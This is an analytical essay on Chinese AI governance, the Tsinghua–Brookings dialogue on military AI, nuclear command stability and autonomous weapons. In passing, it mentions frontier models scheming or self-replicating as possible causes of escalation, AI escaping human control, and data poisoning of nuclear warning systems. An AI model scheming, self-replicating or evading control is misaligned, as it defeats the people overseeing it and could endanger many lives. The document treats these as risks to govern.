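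The third element is a preference for light-touch tools, such as the regulatory sandboxes in his 2026 speech. In 2024 he also encouraged companies to regulate themselves and to learn from self-regulation in civil aviation and nuclear power. These examples are an odd fit for a light approach, because airlines and reactor operators also need a regulator's approval before they can fly an aircraft or start a reactor.

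The 2023 generative AI rules, which regulators softened within three months of publishing a draft, are probably the best example of agile governance. The pilot zones were an earlier attempt at it, and used feedback from local trials instead of a long national study.

### The European and American alternatives

Kuo's outline of the interview describes the European approach to AI governance as comprehensive, the American one as a patchwork, and the Chinese one as modular and adaptive. The European Union put most of its AI rules into a single law, the AI Act, which sorts uses by risk. The United States has no equivalent federal law. When Xue spoke in 2024, its main national measure was an October 2023 presidential order that required developers of the most powerful systems to notify the government when they trained them. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. China has issued separate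 rules for problems such as synthetic media and generative AI, and has added AI to its revised Cybersecurity Law.

China's approach can look adaptive or untidy, depending on the observer. ISDP calls the current provisions "fragmented and incremental", and reports that some Chinese experts want a comprehensive national AI law for this reason. Separate rules are easier to change one at a time, but they leave gaps, and a company whose product falls under several has to work out how they fit together.

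In his 2026 speech, Xue described the EU's data protection regulation as a reflection of Europe's culture and society. By the same reasoning, agile governance may suit a country where ministries can issue binding measures quickly but be hard to copy where a legislature or court can delay them. Xue wants to shorten expert review, consultation and due process, which are also the steps at which people outside government can object.

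### The crackdown on technology firms

Chinese regulators' actions against technology companies from late 2020 are the hardest case for agile governance. After the entrepreneur Jack Ma criticised financial regulation in a speech in October 2020, his company Ant had to cancel its stock market listing. Regulators then investigated other firms. According to ECIPE's *The Peculiar Case of DiDi* (2021), DiDi, a ride-hailing company with 600 million users, announced in December 2021 that it would leave the New York Stock Exchange in response to calls from the Chinese authorities.

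Kuo's outline offers two readings of the crackdown, as a failure of the model or as "agility of a different kind". Only its speed fits Xue's description well. Officials used heavy tools and treated companies more as targets than as partners. The committee's principles had included avoiding platform monopolies since 2019, so companies had some warning of the general direction, but they could not have learned from that text when officials would act or how severely.

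*China Walks Perilous AI Tightrope*, published by the Washington think tank CEPA, argues that the crackdown was "not an anomaly". Regulators used an antitrust law from 2008 that they had not previously enforced, and CEPA thinks officials can use China's many AI rules in the same way when they see a threat to stability. If so, light enforcement now is a poor guide to how officials will apply the same rules later. One case shows that officials can use rules this way, but it can't establish that they intend to do so with AI.

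### Uncertainty, discretion and irreversible harm

Companies need to know what the rules will be when they decide whether to invest, and frequent changes make this harder. Xue partly conceded this in 2024, when he named worries about unstable policy in China's capital market as one cause of short-sighted investment and called for a predictable as well as agile framework. Those two goals conflict, though perhaps less than they seem. A company can probably plan around small revisions that officials announce and discuss beforehand, and the crackdown damaged confidence so much because it followed a long period of lax enforcement.

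Discretion is a more serious problem. CEPA reports that officials have unofficially eased the licensing requirement for generative AI, so that providers now seem to need only to file a security assessment. This helps providers, but they can't rely on an unwritten concession. In arguing for partnership, Xue explains why regulators and companies should share information, but not what protects a company when the regulator changes its mind. The opposite danger is that officials who depend on companies for their knowledge of AI will come to see the risks as the companies do.

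The objection I find most convincing is that some harm can't be undone, and revising rules based on experience works only if the experience is survivable. Societies developed traffic laws for cars, Xue's own comparison, while people were already dying on the roads. That terrible way of learning worked for cars, but it would not work for an AI system that escaped human control.

Xue takes that possibility seriously, and parts of his programme respond to it. The 2019 principle on agile governance calls for research on risks before they appear, and in 2026 he wanted systems monitored while they run, with people making the final decision. He could also reply that a slow, comprehensive law might arrive after the disaster too. But however quickly rules are made, somebody still has to decide whether a dangerous model must pass a test before its release, and a light rule that officials plan to correct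 later is a bad substitute for that test. Xue's own remark that misuse is cheap and prevention expensive also supports testing before release.

Senior leaders have begun to speak about the lag in stronger terms. At the Dalian meeting where Xue gave his interview, Premier Li Qiang warned that the risk of technology getting out of control had grown and that the consequences could be severe if governance did not keep pace. Xinhua's *(Summer Davos) China to continue to participate in global governance on AI* (2026) reports that he promised more effective regulation, but mentions no requirement to test models before release.

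## The Tsinghua–Brookings talks on military AI from 2019

Fu Ying's centre, CISS, and the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, held the first round of a private Track II dialogue on AI and national security in Beijing in October 2019. The following month, Fu said that China's work on AI norms had to connect with America's. The talks have continued through two changes of US president and a pandemic, and by June 2026 CISS counted 14 rounds. Some participants think the talks helped bring about a 2024 statement on AI and nuclear weapons by the two countries' presidents, but that is harder to establish.

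### Who took part and who paid

The idea for the talks came out of a session on AI at Tsinghua's World Peace Forum in July 2019. In the Brookings webinar *How Will Artificial Intelligence Impact Security Relations* (2025), Xiao Qian recalled that Brookings asked Fu after the session whether the two institutions could start a dialogue. Fu launched the project with John Allen, a retired American officer. In *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI* (2020), Fu and Allen describe three day-long meetings in the first 15 months.

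Chris Meserole, who helped start the talks at Brookings, gave two reasons for them in the webinar. People in both capitals were talking about an AI arms race, and he feared that two countries building up without contact could end up in a conflict neither wanted. He also thought that nuclear nonproliferation norms had begun between two powers and then spread, and that AI norms might do the same.

The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation funded the talks, according to Brookings' April 2024 statement, *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. Brookings does not give the amounts. The Australian businessman Andrew Forrest, who founded Minderoo, spoke at the end of the twelfth round. His slogan for military AI, "no harm to citizens", goes well beyond anything the two teams have agreed.

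Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's under secretary for policy under President Biden, has led the American side in recent years. Jacquelyn Schneider, who directs war games at Stanford's Hoover Institution, designed many of the exercises. Tucker Hamilton, a former chief of AI testing for the US Air Force, and Michael Sellitto of the AI company Anthropic chaired sessions in February 2025, according to Tsinghua CISS's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue Round XII on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2025). The Chinese participants the organisers name are mostly scholars, including Xiao, Da Wei, Lu Chuanying, Sun Chenghao and Dong Ting, a CISS fellow. Xiao said that more than 20 other Chinese experts contribute but do not always attend.

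After meeting in Beijing, the teams met in third countries, or online during the pandemic. They now usually meet in Munich, where they held rounds in February of 2024, 2025 and 2026. The thirteenth round was in Dubai in November 2025. Xiao and Zhu (2024), in *Opportunities in Dialogues Regarding AI*, report that the teams kept to two rounds a year even when relations between the governments were at their worst.

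### From memos to war games

The teams exchanged memos before the early rounds. Meserole thinks the most useful ones were about how AI systems fail. If a country believes that its rival doesn't understand these failures, it will expect the rival to rush unsafe weapons into service and will be tempted to cut its own safety work to keep up. A memo in which Chinese experts describe the same failures as American experts weakens that reason to cut safety work, but only a little if the experts don't know what their own army's engineers think.

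The teams first focused on AI-enabled weapons. They discussed how such weapons identify targets, what data they learn from and whether they can comply with international law. Because real cases were scarce, the teams invented scenarios. Xiao and Zhu mention scenarios about autonomous weapons, intelligent systems in space and the deep ocean, and large models that advise commanders in battle.

Schneider wrote scenarios about accidents that could have happened to either country, so that nobody had to defend their own side. Her first scenarios were simple, and at least one involved nuclear weapons. At later in-person meetings, Chinese and American participants played on the same team and tried to contain an accidental escalation during a conventional war. The two sides also took turns writing the scenarios, and Schneider found that the differences between them showed which dangers each side took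 most seriously.

Lu remembered the players repeatedly insisting on keeping a human in the loop. That is mildly encouraging, but a commander who expects to lose a ship in the next minute may have less reason to insist on it than scholars in an exercise.

Since about 2023, the agenda has moved from weapons towards AI systems in general. The twelfth round covered more than 20 terms, including catastrophic and existential risk. In Dubai, the teams worked on sorting risks into tiers and defining "loss of control", and ran exercises on non-state actors and on AI systems that behave inconsistently, according to Tsinghua CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security Successfully Held* (2025). In the fourteenth round, they discussed biological security and how to keep AI systems aligned with human intentions, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS Hosts the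 XIV Round of U.S.-China Dialogue on AI* (2026).

The change reflects developments in AI, but it probably also makes the talks easier. A terrorist with a capable AI model threatens both countries, and the two teams can discuss that threat without discussing their own countries' weapons.

### How the glossary works

Kahl said that the lack of shared definitions had limited the early discussions. The teams took encouragement from the joint glossary of nuclear terms that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council published in 2022 after ten years of work. But each team compiled its own glossary rather than negotiating common definitions with the other. The two glossaries cover roughly the same list of terms, so readers can compare them, and quote each government's published documents where possible.

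The teams discussed the first six terms in Munich in February 2024, and the American glossary appeared that August. The American team added nine terms in March 2025 and one in January 2026, according to Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024). Xiao and Zhu write of a "consensus on 25 terms". The published definitions often differ, so the teams must mostly have agreed on which terms mattered and what each side understood by them.

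The American team took its definition of "autonomous weapon system" from the Pentagon's directive on the subject. The definition covers any weapon that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", even if an operator is watching and could stop it.

The Chinese team took its definition from a working paper that China submitted to UN arms control talks in 2022. The paper divides autonomous weapons into two kinds. According to Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), an "unacceptable" one has five characteristics:

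- it carries enough force to kill;
- no human intervenes or has control at any point in the mission;
- nobody can stop it once it has started;
- it kills regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets;
- it learns from its surroundings and expands its functions beyond what humans predicted.

An "acceptable" weapon may be highly autonomous, but it stays under human control, lets a human intervene at any time and complies with the laws of war. The natural reading of the paper is that a weapon is unacceptable only if it has all five characteristics. On that reading, the two definitions classify some plausible weapons as follows.

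| Weapon | American definition | Chinese definition |
|---|---|---|
| A gun that picks its own targets while an operator can stop it | Autonomous | Acceptable, if it complies with the laws of war |
| A drone that loses radio contact, then finds and attacks tanks by itself | Autonomous | Neither acceptable nor unacceptable |
| A machine that kills anyone it meets, learns as it goes and has no off switch | Autonomous | Unacceptable |

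The drone fits neither category. Nobody can intervene after it loses contact, so it doesn't count as acceptable, but it attacks only tanks and doesn't learn, so it lacks two of the five characteristics of an unacceptable weapon. Armies have a strong reason to build such drones, because an enemy can jam radio links.

Suppose the two governments promised each other not to field autonomous weapons. American officials would think they had given up both the gun and the drone. Chinese officials could believe they had given up only the machine with no off switch, which hardly any commander would want. Each government might then keep its promise as it understood it and still accuse the other of cheating.

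The definitions also serve different purposes. The American one describes a category of weapons, while other rules determine what is permitted. The Pentagon's directive requires that commanders be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over force, and senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The Chinese definition identifies the weapons China considers unacceptable, which it proposed banning while regulating the rest.

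Xiao and Zhu acknowledge that the teams still disagreed about the difference between autonomy and intelligence. Kania (2020) notes in *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation* that Chinese writers on weapons use separate words for "autonomous", "intelligentized" and "unmanned". The Chinese team wrote a definition of "intelligent weapons" based on twenty years of Chinese scholarship. For comparison, the American team had only a technical definition of intelligence in unmanned systems, taken from a standards agency's framework. Americans therefore can't assume that "intelligent weapons", as a Chinese officer uses the term, matches the Pentagon's category.

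None of this is binding. The American team stresses that its definitions are not official, and the Chinese team calls "meaningful human control" a concept that scholars developed, not an official military term. Still, the comparison is probably the most useful result of the talks, because a negotiator can use it without believing what the other side says about its intentions.

### What the two sides agreed

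By April 2024, according to Brookings, the talks had produced three substantive points of agreement. The first was that AI-enabled weapons should be used in line with international law, particularly the duties to distinguish civilians from combatants and to keep harm to civilians in proportion to the military gain. The second was that such weapons should operate under appropriate human oversight or control. The third was that humans, not AI systems, must control and be responsible for the final decision to use nuclear weapons.

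The first point restates law that both countries already accept. In the second, the word "appropriate" obscures much of the disagreement, as the glossary shows. The third is more specific because it identifies one decision and who must make it.

Fu's *Intelligence, Humanity, and Major-Power Responsibility* describes how the teams also tried to build norms against using AI weapons on civilian infrastructure such as nuclear power plants and large dams. These norms would have restricted what AI weapons could target, but Brookings did not list them among the agreed points.

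### Did the talks prepare the Biden–Xi statement?

At their meeting in Lima in November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. (Qi Haotian puts the statement in December in the 2026 collection by Xiao and colleagues, though Sun gives the right month in the same volume.)

The order of events is consistent with the talks having had influence. The two presidents had agreed in November 2023 to set up official talks on AI, but Lau reported in *China, US see the risks AI systems can bring* that their consensus contained no specifics about military uses. Brookings published the scholars' understanding on nuclear weapons in April 2024, seven months before Lima.

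However, the US Nuclear Posture Review of October 2022 had already committed Washington to keeping a human in the loop for decisions to use nuclear weapons, and in May 2024 a State Department official publicly urged China and Russia to make a similar commitment. Xi's endorsement of the principle in Lima was new. Since Washington didn't need Brookings to persuade it, the claim of influence depends on whether CISS helped to persuade Beijing.

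Participants differ in how much influence they claim for the talks. Forrest made the strongest claim at the January 2025 webinar, saying that the progress on human control over nuclear weapons "came from the publication of a common glossary". As stated, this is unlikely, because the American glossary has no entry on nuclear launch decisions. Kahl said more carefully that the agreement had come to light in the talks and that the team was proud the presidents had endorsed it, which is true whether or not anyone in Lima knew about the talks. Meserole saw "some evidence" for his theory that norms could spread from a bilateral dialogue. Qi wrote in 2026 that Track II talks in general had had "tangible policy impact", but gave no example of a decision they had changed.

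The scholars had at least one possible way to influence officials. According to Xiao and Zhu, both think tanks invited official observers and sent summary reports to government departments. Chinese officials who read those reports would have learned that their own experts were comfortable with the principle and that the American participants had not attached difficult conditions to it. This could have made it easier for Beijing to agree.

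The two governments may also have reached the commitment without the scholars' influence. American officials had asked for it, and China gave up almost nothing by agreeing, since the statement required no inspections or changes to weapons. Biden was about to leave office, and both governments may have wanted something to announce at his last meeting with Xi. Kahl was a senior Pentagon official when the 2022 review came out, so he may have brought his government's position into the dialogue rather than taken a new one from it.

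The talks probably helped a little by testing the wording on Chinese experts before the presidents had to use it. A stronger claim would require a dated report from CISS to a ministry or a Chinese official's account of why Beijing agreed, and the participants have offered neither.

Events between the April statement and Lima also count against a strong claim. Brookings had presented the dialogue as groundwork for the official talks in May 2024, but Ryan Hass, who directs its China centre, later called those talks "shambolic" because the two governments arrived with different expectations.

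### Objections to Track II and the replies

R. David Edelman, a former US official who takes part in the dialogue, argues for Track II talks in general in *From Geneva* (2026), a Brookings podcast with Hass. He says officials don't have time for hundred-hour discussions and fifty-page studies, so they rely on outsiders to explore where policies might overlap. Governments can then adopt an idea or deny any connection with it. Edelman claims only that outsiders may have better ideas than would otherwise be available, not that they have better access than diplomats. Hass adds that progress is uneven and some meetings seem to achieve nothing.

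Critics can reasonably object to the talks' secrecy. CISS names the chairs and speakers of recent rounds in its notices, but not most of the 30 to 40 members, and outsiders can't check who conceded what. Such talks can be more open. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2025), which runs an unofficial dialogue on the digital economy, published a list of delegates and agreed recommendations to both governments.

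Meserole argues that people spoke more freely because they knew the early meetings were private, and that dinners and side conversations built personal trust that kept the group going during the years it met online. He said the teams published nothing about the dialogue for a few years, but Fu and Allen wrote about it after only 14 months. His argument is persuasive for keeping the discussions themselves private, especially those about nuclear war, but weaker for withholding a list of members years later.

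A more serious problem is that the talks seem to have little connection to the Chinese military. When a journalist at the webinar asked how the two countries' military uses of AI compared, Schneider answered that nobody on the panel could speak for either side's military, and that the United States had published its policies while the American team was still waiting for similar documents from China. The glossary has the same problem, since the Chinese team had to rely partly on a 2011 army dictionary, encyclopaedias and a diplomatic working paper for military terms.

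Earlier in the webinar, Xiao had argued more generally that scholars should research a subject before governments are ready to discuss it. The official observers and summary reports are a better answer, but Xiao and Zhu don't say which departments received the reports. If the People's Liberation Army was not among them, the agreed principles may never have reached the people who design and buy the weapons.

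In his reply to Sisson in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, a joint paper by members of both delegations, Kahl explains why verification is also difficult. Arms control is hardest when inspectors can't tell military goods from civilian ones. With AI, they also can't easily tell a drone that carries the software from one that doesn't, and an inspection close enough to find out could expose military secrets. Lu draws a similar lesson from cyberspace, where states agreed on rules for responsible behaviour and then accused each other of breaking them, because nobody could prove what had happened.

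Sun points to the subtler difficulty that a person can have a formal role in a decision but merely approve what the machine recommends. The Lima statement has this weakness, because a leader who had three minutes and one recommendation from an AI system would still formally be in control.

Kahl suggests starting with steps that would be worth taking even without inspections. The two militaries could notify each other of exercises with AI-enabled drones, exchange their principles for testing AI without handing over code, or promise that a human will authorise any use of weapons when their ships and aircraft meet in peacetime. He also proposes a pledge not to use AI to interfere with each other's nuclear command systems. These steps would mainly reduce accidents and misunderstandings, and would do little to restrain a government that had decided to cheat.

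Even choosing where to begin is hard. Melanie Sisson of Brookings notes in the joint paper that there is no accepted way to estimate how likely an AI-powered military crisis is, so the usual method of multiplying probability by harm doesn't work. She suggests counting the scenarios in which a type of system could cause a crisis, or ranking systems by how soon they will be ready for use. Sun would begin with the systems closest to deployment and keep watching the others, because an immature technology can advance suddenly.

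The last objection is that Beijing can use friendly talks to influence American policy. CISS describes its mission as serving China's foreign policy, and its scholars use the dialogue to support political arguments. Fu cites it as a model of cooperation while criticising American technology restrictions in the same article, and Xiao both cites such talks and asks Washington to change its mindset in one essay. Meserole said that the early memos had helped to counter people who wanted to rush military AI systems into service. He meant this as a success, but a sceptic would ask whether anyone used the memos to slow down the Chinese army.

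Edelman replies that the talks depend on mutual interest, not trust. Neither country gains if a criminal group uses AI to make a pathogen, or if a faulty system starts a war. This works well for risks that both sides fear equally, but less well for limits on weapons, where a country that is honestly persuaded to hold back can still lose out to one that isn't. Participants have so far asked neither government for a major concession, so both the danger of manipulation and the benefit of the talks have been small.

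### Talks with Europeans and with Carnegie

CISS and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a mediation organisation in Geneva, have also run a series of meetings between Chinese and European experts. They held four in 2024 and 2025 and a fifth in 2026. One scenario concerned an AI system that advises naval commanders and mistakes a civilian ship for a threat. Another concerned who is accountable when an AI-enabled weapon has unintended consequences in a war zone.

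The participants favoured starting with technical problems such as bias and unreliable systems, and wanted to slow some AI-assisted decisions to leave time for human judgement. Tsinghua CISS's *Summary and Key Outcomes China–Europe Track II Dialogue* (2026) ends with a recommendation to invite observers from defence and foreign ministries. The Brookings series already had official observers, so the European dialogue was apparently further from government.

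Tsinghua CISS held an online meeting with the Carnegie Endowment, another Washington think tank, in April 2025. Experts discussed competition and cooperation between China and the United States and the spread of AI to developing countries, but said little about weapons. They agreed that the two countries should coordinate more on AI safety standards and share their experience of regulation, according to Tsinghua CISS's *CISS and Carnegie Endowment for International Peace Co-host* (2025). Lu told the meeting that developing countries want AI for growth but often lack the capacity to manage its risks.

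## Research on military AI and nuclear stability

Two years before the Tsinghua–Brookings talks began, SIIS (the Shanghai city institute) and the Carnegie Endowment started a joint project on the danger of hackers from one country getting into the systems that control the other's nuclear weapons. Scholars at Peking University and Fudan have since asked how AI changes that danger. They worry mainly that AI could help a strong country find a weaker one's nuclear weapons, or mislead the people in charge of them, and so give both countries reasons to fire sooner.

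### Retaliation, command and stability

A country has second-strike capability if it can still retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. A government confident of this can wait before acting in a crisis. To retaliate, it also needs nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the systems that warn of an attack and carry orders to nuclear forces. *China-U.S. Cyber-Nuclear C3 Stability* (Perkovich, Levite and colleagues, 2021), the report of the SIIS–Carnegie project, counts power supplies and other supporting equipment as part of NC3, because an attacker could prevent a nuclear force from retaliating by disabling that equipment.

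Strategic stability is a state in which no nuclear power has reason to strike first, or to build up its forces in fear of a first strike. Perkovich and colleagues found that China and the United States share no definition of it. The United States bases its policy towards Russia, but not its policy towards China, on the assumption that each country is vulnerable to the other's nuclear weapons. China's main concern is therefore that the United States wants to be able to destroy China's nuclear force before it can retaliate. American strategists worry more that China will use force against its neighbours, several of them US allies, and that its growing arsenal is meant to keep the United States out of such a war.

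Chinese scholars also consider how missile defence and cyber weapons affect strategic stability, and some apply the concept to outer space, according to Brookings' *Chinese perspectives on strategic stability engagement with the United States*. AI fits easily into this approach. An American officer could see software that tracks mobile missiles as a way to protect Japan, while a Chinese officer could see it as preparation for a first strike.

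### Qi Haotian's three levels

In *China-U.S. Coopetition in AI's Military Applications*, Qi (2026) sorts the effects of military AI into three levels. At the tactical level, AI processes intelligence faster, makes drones more autonomous and shortens the time between seeing a target and firing at it. Qi thinks that competition is most direct at this level, but that the effects remain fairly limited unless an incident spills over.

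At the operational level, which covers a whole theatre of war, AI combines information from many sources and helps commanders coordinate ships, aircraft and missiles. Qi fears that events at this level could move too fast for commanders to control, or that AI could "seduce" them into action, turning an isolated incident into a war. At the strategic level, which concerns nuclear deterrence, AI could expose hidden weapons or cause leaders to misjudge an attack.

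The levels are less separate in practice than in theory. A drone that finds tanks could probably be trained to find mobile missile launchers, so an army could threaten its rival's nuclear force with equipment it bought for conventional warfare.

Qi's most useful point is that the role of AI in nuclear forces extends well beyond the decision to use the weapons. He describes AI as embedded at many points in large systems of people and machines. The two presidents' 2024 statement on nuclear weapons covers only the last of these points, the decision itself.

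Qi also thinks the rivalry is worse than an ordinary security dilemma, in which countries arm themselves out of mutual fear even though they only want to keep what they have, because he believes China and the United States both also want to use AI to shift the balance in their favour. This is surprisingly frank for a Chinese scholar. *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), a white paper from China's State Council Information Office, describes the country's defence policy as purely defensive and rules out any AI arms race.

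### Finding hidden launchers

Countries protect nuclear missiles partly by hiding them, for example on mobile trucks or submarines. Qi argues that AI-assisted reconnaissance makes it more likely that the stronger side could find and destroy these missiles. The stronger side would then be tempted to strike, and the weaker side could face a "use it or lose it" choice.

Better detection reduces the number of nuclear launchers expected to survive an attack. Suppose a country has 100 launchers, and an attacker destroys each launcher it locates with probability 0.9. If the attacker locates a share *f* of them, the expected number of survivors is 100 × (1 − 0.9*f*).

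| Share located (invented) | Destroyed | Surviving | Launchers needed for 64 to survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 36 | 64 | 100 |
| 80% | 72 | 28 | about 229 |
| 95% | about 86 | about 14 | about 441 |

As detection improves, each further gain removes a larger share of the force that can retaliate. A modest improvement from 80% to 95% halves that force. If the attacker's missile defences then stopped half of the surviving missiles, about seven would get through.

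The last column shows why detection could also drive an arms race. If its rival can locate 95% of its launchers, a country needs more than four times as many to keep 64 survivors, assuming the new ones are no harder to find. It could instead hide its launchers better, which might be cheaper, or prepare to launch as soon as it detects an incoming attack, which would be much more dangerous.

In practice, much depends on what each side believes. The defender doesn't know how many of its launchers the rival has located, so a mere rumour of a breakthrough might frighten it into building more or firing early. The attacker is uncertain too. If it expects to locate 95% of the launchers but locates only 80%, four times as many survive to retaliate, and that risk gives a sensible leader reason not to attack. Qi describes detection as a possibility and doesn't estimate how well it works today, so he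 identifies a danger without showing how close it is.

### Less time and worse information

Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan discusses AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, a May 2026 brief for the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, a Seoul-based group of former officials and experts. He grants that AI could make NC3 faster and more resilient and give leaders a better picture of events, but says that in a crisis it could also give them more information than they can absorb and less time to decide.

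Faster analysis can give leaders more time to decide. If software identifies a missile launch two minutes earlier, a leader has two more minutes to think. That extra time disappears if the rival uses its own AI to attack faster, or if officers come to expect an answer as quickly as the software produces a recommendation.

Qi warns that algorithms can be biased or opaque and their training data flawed. Jiang adds the risk of data poisoning, in which an attacker plants false examples in the data a system learns from or analyses. A warning system with poisoned data might classify a routine missile test as an attack, or an attack as a routine test, and its operators might not be able to tell why.

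Jiang also mentions problems with synthetic data (artificial examples made to train a model). These problems are presumably hard to avoid in nuclear warning, since there are no records of a large nuclear attack from which a system could learn. Engineers have to simulate one, and the simulation may not resemble what an enemy would do.

To show that AI could escalate a crisis, Jiang cites a King's College London study in which advanced models tended to choose nuclear weapons in 95% of simulated crises. The study is a good reason not to let a language model advise on nuclear strategy, but it is weaker evidence that a program that sorts radar signals would escalate a crisis, because such a program doesn't choose a strategy. Jiang also lists scheming and self-replication by frontier models among the possible causes of escalation, but does not explain how either could lead to a launch.

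### Space, cyber and nuclear systems

Nuclear and conventional forces often share satellites, radars and communication networks, which researchers call entanglement. A country that attacks the shared equipment for a conventional purpose may seem to be attacking the nuclear force. Carnegie Endowment (2018) gives the example of Russian early-warning radars that also track satellites. The United States might destroy such a radar to protect its own satellites, and Russia could mistake this for the start of a nuclear attack. Cyber operations against shared systems might be especially risky, and China seems particularly concerned about them.

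Perkovich and colleagues identify four situations that worry them most:

- spying inside the core of an adversary's NC3;
- spying on shared systems that support NC3;
- attacking shared systems without meaning to affect their nuclear role;
- a crisis in which a country suspects its rival's intentions and doubts that its own NC3 is secure.

In the first situation, a spy who enters a command network to learn whether an attack is coming may also gain the access needed to shut the network down. The defenders can see the intrusion but not its purpose. If they assume the worst, they may feel pressure to use their weapons while they can still send orders, even though the intruder only wanted reassurance. A third country could create the same fear by disguising its hackers as Chinese or American.

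The project involved people with first-hand knowledge of these systems, whom the Tsinghua–Brookings talks seem to have lacked on the Chinese side. The Chinese team consulted two professors from the army's National Defense University and two researchers from the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which designs China's nuclear weapons. The American experts included a former deputy commander of US Cyber Command. Even so, Jiang says neither government included the project's points in its policy.

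Jiang extends the argument to space. Satellite internet joins space and computer networks, so hackers who attack a satellite or its ground station could also endanger nuclear command. Jamming and lasers can disable a satellite temporarily and are hard to trace, which makes them convenient for testing an opponent during a crisis. He also points to the American "left-of-launch" strategy of using cyber operations and other means to disable enemy missiles before they fire.

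He is less persuasive on Starlink, the satellite network of the American company SpaceX. His comparison is uneven because it sets the 40,000 satellites SpaceX plans to launch against the fewer than 1,000 China already has in orbit. He also suggests that Starlink satellites could carry interceptors or lasers, but offers no evidence that anyone intends to arm them.

### Autonomous weapons

Most of the autonomous weapons that governments debate are not nuclear. In April 2018, China's delegation to UN talks in Geneva announced that it wanted to ban only the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, according to *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018) from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Countries could still develop and build these weapons under such a ban. On the same day as the announcement, the Chinese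 air force released details of a contest for autonomous drone swarms.

China's position paper that month defined these weapons by nearly the same characteristics that the Chinese glossary later took from the 2022 working paper. A writer for Lawfare, an American website on law and security, called the definition very narrow. One of the characteristics is indiscriminate killing, which the laws of war already forbid, so a ban on weapons that have all the characteristics would add little to existing law.

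China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) defends a narrow ban on the grounds that broader restrictions could hamper legitimate defence. A weapon that performs only some steps by itself need not be indiscriminate, and a reconnaissance drone can be highly autonomous without deciding whom to kill. China also sensibly asked participants in the talks to distinguish weapons that attack equipment from weapons that attack people. It cited the international protocol on blinding laser weapons, which also covers a narrow class of weapons, as a model for a ban.

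The weakness of the Chinese proposal is that each country would choose its own measures to keep "acceptable" weapons under human control. China supports exchanging case studies and practices, which might help engineers but would not show whether an army followed its own rules.

Talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which China (2025) called the most appropriate forum for the subject. Decisions there require consensus, so a single country can block a treaty. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" at the convention's review conference in November 2026. *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (Anews, 2026) reports that the conference agreed instead to "elaborate" an instrument within two years and left its legal status open.

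About 100 countries had supported binding rules, and Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* names the United States, Russia and Israel among the opponents. A government reluctant to accept a treaty gives up very little by preferring this forum, though China's preference for it doesn't prove that China opposes a treaty.

Chinese scholars who comment on these weapons mostly want graded limits. In *江天骄解读Anthropic与人工智能军事应用风险及其治理* (Yang 2026), an interview for the state newspaper China Daily that Fudan republished, Sun Chenghao of CISS recommends starting with a minimum agreement on "meaningful human control" over the most dangerous lethal uses, rather than an abstract call for a total ban. He would then write human command and accountability into national policies and treaties. Like Colin Kahl in the Brookings talks, he thinks outsiders would struggle to verify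 limits on military AI.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

A dispute between the US government and the AI company Anthropic prompted the interview. Anthropic refused to let the military use its model, Claude, for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. On 27 February 2026 the administration ordered agencies to phase out Claude over six months, and the Pentagon then named the company a supply-chain risk. OpenAI soon announced a deal to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks.

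Jiang's first objection to the government's demand was technical. In his view, models like Claude are not predictable, robust or safe enough for lethal autonomous weapons, and even a powerful model cannot guarantee reliability in battle. This objection does not depend on who was right politically, and Anthropic's own restrictions are at least consistent with it. It could stop applying as models improve. Jiang also raised a more lasting objection, that autonomous lethal weapons conflict with the legal duties to distinguish civilians from soldiers and to keep a human commander accountable.

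Jiang criticised autonomous lethal weapons in general, which goes further than China's official position. His argument was about American policy, but a critic could fairly apply it to Chinese drones that select their own targets.

Jiang and Sun were also concerned about companies' incentives. Yang quotes Jiang as warning that firms may have to put national security before ethics or face sanctions, and that safety reviews could become "purely cosmetic". Sun thought that punishing a firm for its safeguards would teach others to value contracts over limits. These worries are reasonable, but neither scholar discussed whether a Chinese AI company could refuse a similar request from the People's Liberation Army. That comparison would have made the interview much more useful, though it would probably have been harder to publish in China Daily.

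### Leaving nuclear command systems alone

Jiang recommends that China and the United States explore a commitment not to attack the AI in each other's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) by hacking it or poisoning its data. The idea assumes both countries will use such AI. Sun, writing in the 2026 collection by Xiao and colleagues, considers a complete ban on AI in NC3 unrealistic and wants the two countries to look for red lines they can both accept.

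Perkovich and colleagues had already worked out three forms of a broader pledge not to intrude into the core of nuclear command, control, and communications (NC3). The two governments could agree on a general description of the core, exchange lists of protected systems, or complain about any intruder they detected and expect it to withdraw. The Chinese participants generally welcomed such pledges, while most of the American experts found them inadvisable or impractical.

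No inspection could prove that a rival's hackers are absent from a network. The third form can be partly tested, because a defender can sometimes see whether an intruder leaves after a complaint. But by complaining, the defender also reveals which systems matter and what it can detect. Poisoned data is even harder to police, since it may have entered through an ordinary supplier long before anyone notices.

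A sceptical American would add that the pledge would restrict the United States more than China, if US cyber forces are as superior as China believes, and that the United States would lose valuable warning of an attack. The Chinese experts were sceptical of the pledge the Americans preferred, under which each government would control hackers on its territory and allies under its influence. Each group seems to have preferred the pledge that would restrict its own side least.

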